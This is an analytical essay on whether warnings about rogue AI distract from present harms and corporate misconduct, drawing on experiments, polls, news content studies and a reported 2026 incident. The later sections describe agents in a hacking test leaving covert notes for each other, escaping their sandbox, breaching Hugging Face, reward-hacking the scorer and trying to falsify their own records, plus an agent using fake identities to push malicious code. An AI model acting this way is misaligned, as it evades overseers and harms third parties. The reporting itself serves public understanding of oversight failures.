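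The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms. The text makes the more cautious claim that there is no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was more cautious still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

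The most serious limit of the experiments is that they couldn't have detected a loss of attention. Someone who has forgotten about biased software will remember it when asked on a questionnaire how much harm it could do. If the pandemic studies are right that attention is limited and worry isn't, Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which was less likely to fall than attention.

Participants also read just five headlines in one sitting, far less than people see over months of news. Studies of news content are a better guide to what that coverage contains. The control group read nothing, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests.

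Hoes and Gilardi asked about harms, not about companies' conduct, so their results don't show whether people who fear extinction become less interested in whether a company hid a safety problem. They also finished the fieldwork two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2024 an article about AI escaping human control was speculation. Readers may respond differently now that such an article can be a news report.

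No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. A New York University study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), also asked people about losing control of AI, but it varied how the texts described the machine, not whether they warned of catastrophe. A review from September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for evidence against the distraction claim. It concludes that their result counts against a simple version of that claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

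### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Attention can also be measured without surveys. Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who disclosed that his own work was closer to existential risk than to present harms, complained that people on both sides were making confident claims without looking at any evidence. He compared five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of well-known critics, grants, and the parallel with environmentalism. The searches, follower counts and grants bear on public attention or the money behind it.

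He looked at searches before, during and after the spring of 2023, when the open letter and the extinction statement appeared. Interest grew in "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and several of the people and organisations known for work on present harms, and hardly any of those people and organisations saw a large drop. To separate the effect of the warnings from the general excitement about AI, he fitted a statistical model in which interest in AI drives both interest in existential risk and interest in everything else. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and slightly fewer for "copyright", a subject far wider than AI.

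The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search at once. He admitted that this is false, since a single news story can mention both extinction and bias.

Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster during and after the alarm about rogue AI, and some of their follower counts jumped suddenly. The most likely explanation is that journalists who cover a frightening claim also want somebody to dispute it. If so, the warnings brought these critics an audience, although people who follow a critic of doomsday talk aren't necessarily interested in wage theft or housing discrimination.

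Grants did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, following a grant of $1 million over three years. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these awards may reflect priorities set before the warnings of catastrophe.

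He concluded that the warnings had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, which was a fair reading of weak evidence. That evidence is now mostly of historical interest, because his figures stop in 2023, many academics have since left Twitter (now X), and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that was the best policy example. The revocation doesn't support the distraction claim, because a change of government explains it better than talk of extinction does.

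### Polls since the break-ins

Of the many polls that have asked Americans about AI since July 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most useful for this question because it covers both fear of AI and trust in the companies. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because those figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must hold both views. People can evidently fear AI and also distrust the people who make it.

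Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose between two concerns, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a YouGov survey in mid-September. Neither result clearly shows support for scrutinising companies, because the "humans" who use AI to do harm could also be terrorists or fraudsters.

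Americans still rank present harms and practical dangers above extinction. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40% against 24%) and greater inequality (66% against 36%). If worry about extinction displaced worry about inequality, one might expect Democrats to be less worried about inequality than Republicans.

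In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a similar result from an AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers.

These polls show that both concerns are widespread, but it is harder to tell whether they rise together without the same questions asked before and after July. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figures for human survival or trust in company leaders. Answers to the questions that pollsters did repeat changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing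 too fast, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for a similar question in February.

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rise may be noise, because the September poll had a margin of error of three points. The same poll found that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

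Much of the public's distrust of the industry is older than the break-ins. In March, 76% of Quinnipiac's respondents said that companies weren't transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. There is no sign in the polls that the summer's news about rogue agents reduced this distrust.

Comparing individuals gives better evidence of how the two concerns relate. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, when the extinction statement was in the news. They measured perceived risk with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. People who agreed with one of these tended to agree with the rest, so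 those who feared extinction usually also feared being harmed themselves.

The people who saw more risk also trusted AI companies less. The correlation was moderate (−0.39), but the wording of the questions inflates it somewhat. One of the three questions about trust in companies was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, and anyone who fears losing control of AI will naturally say no. The correlation also can't show which came first. Fear of AI may make people distrust its makers, distrust of the makers may make people fear what they build, or some people may be suspicious in general.

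None of these polls measures how much the public knows about what companies have done, and the worries people report to pollsters may not affect how they vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) warns that when the public doesn't see an issue as pressing, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology lobby.

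## What news coverage of AI risk emphasises

Counts of news articles from 2022 to 2024 don't support the claim that the press writes about human extinction very often, which critics who call rogue AI a distraction tend to assume. The counts come from content analysis, in which researchers sort a large number of articles into categories. They provide very little information about how the press covers corporate misconduct.

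### How researchers count stories

Researchers choose outlets and dates, then collect the articles that contain certain words, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They then write a coding scheme, which is a list of defined categories, and people or language models assign the articles to the categories they fit. If two people who code the same articles separately mostly agree, the definitions are probably clear enough to use.

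Findings about what AI news emphasises depend partly on which outlets researchers study. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that the *New York Times* was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies of AI news, although most people get their news from free websites. Researchers who collect articles automatically have the opposite problem, because their software can't get past paywalls.

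The choice of categories probably matters more. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot could help terrorists make a biological weapon, one researcher might file the story under catastrophic risk, another under criminal misuse and a third under harmful content. All three choices are reasonable, but only the first raises the measured share of coverage about catastrophe.

### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe

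Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published by news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described harm from an AI system and summarised each harm in a sentence, which produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest by the same definitions.

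| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation, unstable financial markets | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
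| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for rare metals | 1.9% |

Among articles about harm, 7.2% mentioned existential risk, 13.0% mentioned discrimination and bias, and 13.6% mentioned privacy. The shares for all harms add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several. Articles mentioning existential risk made up less than 3% of all 42,853 articles whose text the team obtained.

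Societal risks received the most news coverage in every region, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Coverage of existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The critics' complaint fits the coverage of environmental damage best. Bender says the companies would like people to overlook this damage, and existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many articles. But the ratio doesn't show that one subject displaced the other, since editors may have neglected environmental damage for their own reasons.

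These percentages are rough. GPT-4o did so badly on six of the twelve categories that Allaham and colleagues left them out. In each of the six they kept, it found at least 70% of the harms that human coders had put there, but in some, only 60-odd per cent of the harms it picked belonged. If 100 harms belonged in such a category, GPT-4o might find 70 of them and wrongly add about 40, for a total of 110. The total would be nearly right even though more than a third of the harms counted didn't belong. The true figure for existential risk could easily be a few points away from 7.2%, but it is unlikely to be near half.

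The table also doesn't separate present harms from future ones, the distinction critics care about. A prediction that AI will take most office jobs counts as a societal risk, as does the fear that people will lose control of the financial system to AI. Help with making a biological weapon comes under content safety. Catastrophe would therefore make up more than 7.2% under a broad definition, and harm that has already happened would make up less than the top rows suggest.

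In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news coverage in six countries using a different coding scheme. Its seven categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders much more closely this time. The sample was 12,385 articles about harm, and the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each type of risk.

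| Type of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
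| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Allaham and colleagues report that the news stressed socioeconomic and environmental risks overall, but nearly two-thirds of the articles in their sample came from American outlets. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, coverage stressed misuse most. The socioeconomic category is also very broad, covering inequality, lost jobs, the devaluation of creative work, races between AI developers, weak regulation and environmental harm. Since environmental harm appeared in so few articles in the global study, most of this category is presumably about economics.

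The fourth row shows that one American article in five mentions AI system safety, but that category combines AI that pursues its own goals with software that is merely unreliable or hard to explain. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about matters such as ChatGPT's weak guardrails, and right-leaning ones about extinction and loss of control. The share for rogue AI alone must be smaller than 20%, though the table doesn't show by how much. The two studies also share a team, a news database and a period, so they provide little independent support for each other.

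The comparison by political leaning covers only the United States. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. This category combined different concerns, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the right worries more about biased AI. Right-leaning outlets were often complaining about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered cases such as the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition program had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

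In 2018, right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and other ethical questions, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Allaham and colleagues report that Roe and Perkins (2023) found no strong polarisation when they examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI a few years later.

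Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, didn't use a coding scheme, because one would limit what they could find. They used a program to group words that appear in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and in 1.39 million tweets, and then labelled each group. The newspaper topics included computer chips, self-driving cars, job replacement, bias, misinformation, the Hollywood strike and campaigns about existential risk. Existential risk was also a topic on Twitter, where its typical words included "take over" and "wipe out". The researchers don't divide the coverage into shares by type of risk, so their work supports the view that catastrophe is one theme among many but doesn't show how large a theme it is.

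The researchers also carried out 57 interviews with people who work in AI, in 2021 and 2023. The main moral disagreement was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and worries about bias, the environment and the power of big technology companies all counted as reasons for caution. This fits the idea that such worries reinforce each other. But the interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI and may not think like newspaper readers.

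Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning about AI can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. As an example, they cite Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They don't claim to have measured this effect.

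In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles had a cautionary moral more often than articles from the other regions, but adjusting for tone reduced the gap from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. North American coverage seems to be negative in general, and slightly less so about AI. Negative stories made up 33.1% of North American articles about AI, compared with 40.8% of articles that came up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

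The words that distinguished the North American morals included "risk", "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation". People don't usually accuse machines of greed, so some of this caution was probably about people and companies.

From 2022 to 2024, catastrophe was a fairly small part of the coverage of AI's harms. That is an average over nearly three years, though, and the share could have been much larger in some weeks, such as those after the extinction statement of May 2023.

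The figures are also old, and there seems to be no content analysis of coverage since July 2026. Piper and Pearman published in October 2026, but the articles they analysed end in September 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines, ends in July 2025. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) compares how a few outlets described the agents that broke into Hugging Face, including Reuters, which called them "rogue". That is too few stories to show what share of coverage is about rogue AI. The share has probably risen since the break-in, because there are now events to report.

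### How company interests enter a story

A company can influence the news without any mention of extinction, most simply by announcing something. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Brennen and colleagues concluded that reporters often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

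*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes how reporters who are short of time use material from public relations agencies because it is easy to digest, and repeat its claims. Specialist technology sites have even less time. An earlier analysis of five such sites in Brazil found that each averaged 50 articles a day, a rate that leaves little room for investigation. In *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, Brennen advised newsrooms to ask exactly how a system works and to stop using "canned" quotes from press releases.

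If something is crowding out reports of misconduct, it is more likely to be product news than coverage of extinction risk. The 60% and 7.2% figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different countries and years, and one is a share of all AI articles while the other is a share of articles about harm. But the difference is very large, so critics who want more scrutiny of AI companies should probably worry at least as much about articles on new chatbots as about articles on extinction.

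These stories also draw many of their sources from companies. In the British study, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Reuters Institute. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found a stronger tilt towards industry in the *New York Times*, where 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper usually turned to insiders as experts on what a technology could do, and tended to present outsiders as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they said.

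Insiders and outsiders aren't always easy to tell apart, either. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) noted that more and more academic AI researchers had company affiliations, so a professor in a news story may also be paid by a company.

Counts of quotations need some care, because reporters can quote the industry constantly and still be critical of it. A reporter who exposes a company will normally ask it for a reply, so an investigation can add several executives to the total. The *New York Times* is also only one newspaper. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of coverage in the *Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found that the coverage was more nuanced and critical than people had assumed, even though the journalists were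 plainly fascinated by ChatGPT.

Talking about danger doesn't seem to have won companies much coverage either. The media-monitoring firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025 for *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* and found that Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, and Amodei, whose company presents itself as the cautious one, only 4%. ChatGPT's popularity is probably the main reason for Altman's lead. Carma sells media analysis, and its methods are hard to check.

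Reporters may also depend on companies for access. A journalist who needs interviews, early briefings or a first look at a new model has a reason not to offend the company that grants them. This is plausible, but none of these counts measures it, and measuring it would be hard because articles don't show which awkward questions a reporter decided not to ask.

### What counts of stories can't show

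A count of articles measures what outlets publish, not what readers notice or believe. A front-page story and a one-paragraph item on page 20 each count as one article, even if far more people read the first. The experiments with headlines are better evidence about readers, despite their limits.

Counting articles also gives a rewritten press release the same weight as a year-long investigation. Allaham and colleagues credit journalists with exposing the biased software that American courts used to predict reoffending and a child benefits scandal in the Netherlands. Each investigation would add one article or a handful to the count. A newspaper could halve its investigations and still raise the count by publishing more articles about biased AI.

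Corporate misconduct is largely absent from the global study and the six-country comparison because of how the team selected articles. GPT-4o kept only those that described an effect of an AI system. It would probably have excluded an article about a company using restrictive contracts to silence its staff, because that article describes the company's conduct rather than an effect of its AI. The global study did have a category for structural and power-related risks, but this was one of the categories the team didn't report because GPT-4o handled them too badly. These studies therefore can't show whether stories about rogue AI displace stories about misconduct.

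Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI were missing. The scholars thought that tales of superintelligence and miracle cures crowded out accounts of AI in ordinary life, which are less sensational and so attract less advertising money. Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. They acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories rather than the stories themselves, so their conclusion rests on informed opinion.

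To find out what the press missed, researchers would have to start from records that don't depend on journalists, such as court filings and complaints to regulators, and look for cases that never became news. Comparing news coverage with the AI Incident Database, the best-known list of AI incidents, isn't enough because the database draws heavily on newspaper articles. An incident that no reporter covered is likely to be missing from the database too.

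## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the dispute over the word "rogue"

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the complaint that talk of rogue AI shifts blame from companies to machines. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what its staff and its agents did, which readers can use to judge whether the word "rogue" is accurate.

### From the first warnings to the August reports

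OpenAI tests how well its models can hack. The test in this case, ExploitGym, gives AI agents 898 tasks in which they must find and exploit a software security flaw. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and intended each agent to work alone.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service for installing software in May, two months before the attack. Some of the agents also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

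On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it, and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new way out of the test environment.

The AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

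Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company didn't know which model the system used or who was running it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

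OpenAI found out that it was the source only because its agents had also broken into its own systems. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and the next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible. It explained that it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, but did not mention the warnings of May and June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, saying the company was still investigating.

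The warnings became public in August, partly at a security conference and then in two documents OpenAI published on the 26th. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says at one point that they "should have", which is much closer to an admission of fault.

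METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own findings the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

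METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Early news stories had said that they broke in to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

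METR's report has limits that matter for a dispute about blame. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions.

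METR mainly studied the agents' behaviour. Its study did not cover the incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's own investigation. Most of what the public knows about the conduct of OpenAI's staff therefore comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers it had hired, such as the security firm CrowdStrike. This division of labour gives some support to the view that interest in dangerous machines protects companies, but OpenAI chose it, so it is stronger evidence of the company's control over access than of the effect of public fear.

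### What OpenAI chose and what the agents did unprompted

The two OpenAI documents and METR's report make it possible to separate the decisions of staff from the actions that nobody had asked for.

| Stage | What OpenAI's staff did | What the agents did unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Training, May and June | Trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents | Left notes for agents they were supposed to have no contact with, and reached the internet |
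| Warnings, late May to 7 July | Let a test continue after an alert, then restarted testing after closing the known weaknesses | Took control of a shared service, and set up a second message board after OpenAI had wiped the first |
| The test, from 7 July | Left off the safeguards that protect customers, didn't run an available monitoring system, and allowed very long attempts at tasks that may have been impossible | Left the test environment, picked Hugging Face as a target, used other people's credentials and broke in |
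| Scoring | Checked only whether the answer was right | Tried to falsify records of their own actions to get past a check that didn't exist |

Some of the decisions in the middle column are easier to justify than others. Leaving off the safeguards was deliberate and had a sensible purpose, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Allowing long attempts at very hard tasks has a similar justification. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a system that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the system after learning what had happened.

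The decision to restart on 7 July looks even worse because staff knew by then that agents in a hacking test had taken over a service inside the company. The leaders who handled that incident hadn't realized that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. This is an ordinary failure to pass information along, and a company can prevent it without a theory of how AI minds work.

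There is human influence in the right-hand column too. OpenAI found that in training the main model had sometimes been rewarded for getting an answer by unintended means, such as breaking into the program it was supposed to recreate and copying it. Engineers call this reward hacking. Rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did, so OpenAI had unknowingly been reinforcing behaviour it didn't want. Nobody prompted the agents to break into Hugging Face, but training had probably made that kind of behaviour more likely.

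The missing safeguards also mattered a great deal. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to break into systems outside their task. Early experiments found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Critics of the word "rogue" can take this as evidence that the company's choices made the difference. But a hundredth of the 700 agents is still seven, and it took only one to start the message board. Nobody can predict from the lower rate how many would have joined in, because the agents influenced one another.

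Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report doesn't give the prompt, the written instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without the prompt, it is hard to judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within bounds. But the agents' reasoning shows that some of them treated the attack as out of bounds. One wrote that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. Others refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

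In late July Reuters reported that earlier tests had produced cases in which "monitoring systems had been disconnected" (quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*). Reuters attributed this to one unnamed person and couldn't establish any link to the attack on Hugging Face, so the report doesn't show that people or agents switched off the monitoring during the attack. The wording also leaves open who or what disconnected the systems in the tests. This matters because agents evading oversight would be much more alarming than carelessness by staff.

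### The same event in different headlines

Journalists described the break-in with either the machine or the company as the main actor, and each choice left something out:

- NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints* names no company. It also turns a claim by unnamed sources into a plain fact.
- Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* names the company, but only to identify the agent. A reader can't tell that OpenAI had switched off safeguards.
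- The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* avoids "rogue", but it doesn't tell the reader whether OpenAI meant its models to do this.
- ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* makes the company the attacker. Someone who read nothing else might think that OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face on purpose.
- Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the company's failure first, but a reader could take the intruders for ordinary criminals whom OpenAI had failed to report.

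OpenAI's own headline of 21 July was "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the headline presents the two companies as partners and doesn't identify an attacker or a victim.

OpenAI's July post doesn't use the word "rogue", but Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* both attributed the idea to the company. The journalists didn't invent the general picture, since OpenAI did describe its models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths". But the post is not good evidence for critics who say that OpenAI planted the word itself.

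Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also blamed an AI agent, but it appeared the day before OpenAI's admission and only repeated what Hugging Face had announced. At that point nobody could have named OpenAI as the company involved.

Reporters can describe an AI as rogue and still investigate the company behind it. Forlini's headline calls the event a "rogue AI attack", but her article explains that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company didn't know about the breach for a week, and it lists what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes "misbehaving bots" that colluded in secret, in a story that opens with OpenAI's staff failing to notice for weeks. These are only a few examples, however, and many people read no further than the headline.

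### Incidents at other companies

Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The companies described the incidents differently. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's cases dated back to April and happened in "misconfigured" evaluations.

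"Misconfigured" is less frightening than "rogue" and at least points to something people did. But it suggests a minor settings error, and leaves open who made the error, who should have checked, and why the breaches took months to become public. A company that wants to limit damage to its reputation might well prefer the word.

It may also be the more accurate word for some incidents. If staff tell an agent to attack a system and accidentally connect it to real ones, the agent can break into a real company while following its instructions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth took this view of the Anthropic case, saying on the BBC that the agents had only done "exactly what human beings told them to do" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *‘Going rogue’*). The OpenAI case is different because the agents had to break through a barrier that OpenAI had set up to contain them.

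Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, produced behaviour that is harder to attribute to instructions. Ahmed reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute said it had not specifically prompted the agent's behaviour. The institute has no AI model to sell, so advertising doesn't explain why it published this story.

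The advertising theory also fits poorly with an incident that OpenAI did not initially disclose. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. If OpenAI had regarded rogue agents as good publicity, it would have had little reason to keep quiet. Ordinary corporate secrecy explains the silence much better. That explanation supports the critics' charge of misconduct but weakens their account of the motive.

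### The case against "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview summarised by the institute that the real story was OpenAI's failure to do basic engineering that could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. She called the idea that OpenAI's models have autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" for the company, because it excuses OpenAI and makes its products look powerful.

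The August reports support the first half of her case better than the second. OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings and hadn't run a monitoring system. Heeding the warnings or running the system might have stopped the attack. But "perfectly" is too strong, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Good engineering reduces the damage from such flaws but can't guarantee that there are none.

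The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and that the system had followed "specific instructions" in its prompt. He is right about the safeguards but only partly right about the instructions. OpenAI did tell the agents to pursue complex attacks, but it says they were supposed to attack only the targets in the test. Cools was speaking two days after OpenAI's admission, when little else was public.

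The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there had been no rogue agent, because ExploitGym agents are meant to break into servers. He thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. In August it emerged that hundreds of agents had also cooperated without permission and tried to falsify their own records. Neither was part of the test, so Newport's explanation now looks incomplete, though his complaint about sloppiness has held up well.

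The law professor Kate Klonick makes the most developed argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), which distinguishes three reactions to the break-in. Enthusiasts said it happened because OpenAI's models are so good. People worried about extinction gave the same explanation but were horrified. Security specialists said it happened because OpenAI had done a bad job, and one of them, Dan Guido, called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick sides mostly with the specialists.

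Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own failure in a tone of awe, so that the apology also worked as an advertisement, though she doesn't accuse the company of staging the crisis. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products. Her main worry is that lawmakers who think the problem is an overpowerful machine will ask for a way to switch it off, when they should be asking for rules on how companies test.

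Klonick concluded in July that the agents "escaped because someone left the door open." It is now known that OpenAI had put barriers in place and the agents broke through them. But the company had learned a few days before the escape that agents could get through, and it fixed what it had found and started again without watching closely. That is arguably more serious than leaving a door open once, so the case for blaming OpenAI is stronger now than when Klonick made it, even though she was wrong about how the agents escaped.

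Other critics object to describing any machine in human terms. *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli's October 2026 advice column in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the Associated Press had warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Following this advice would have improved most of the headlines above.

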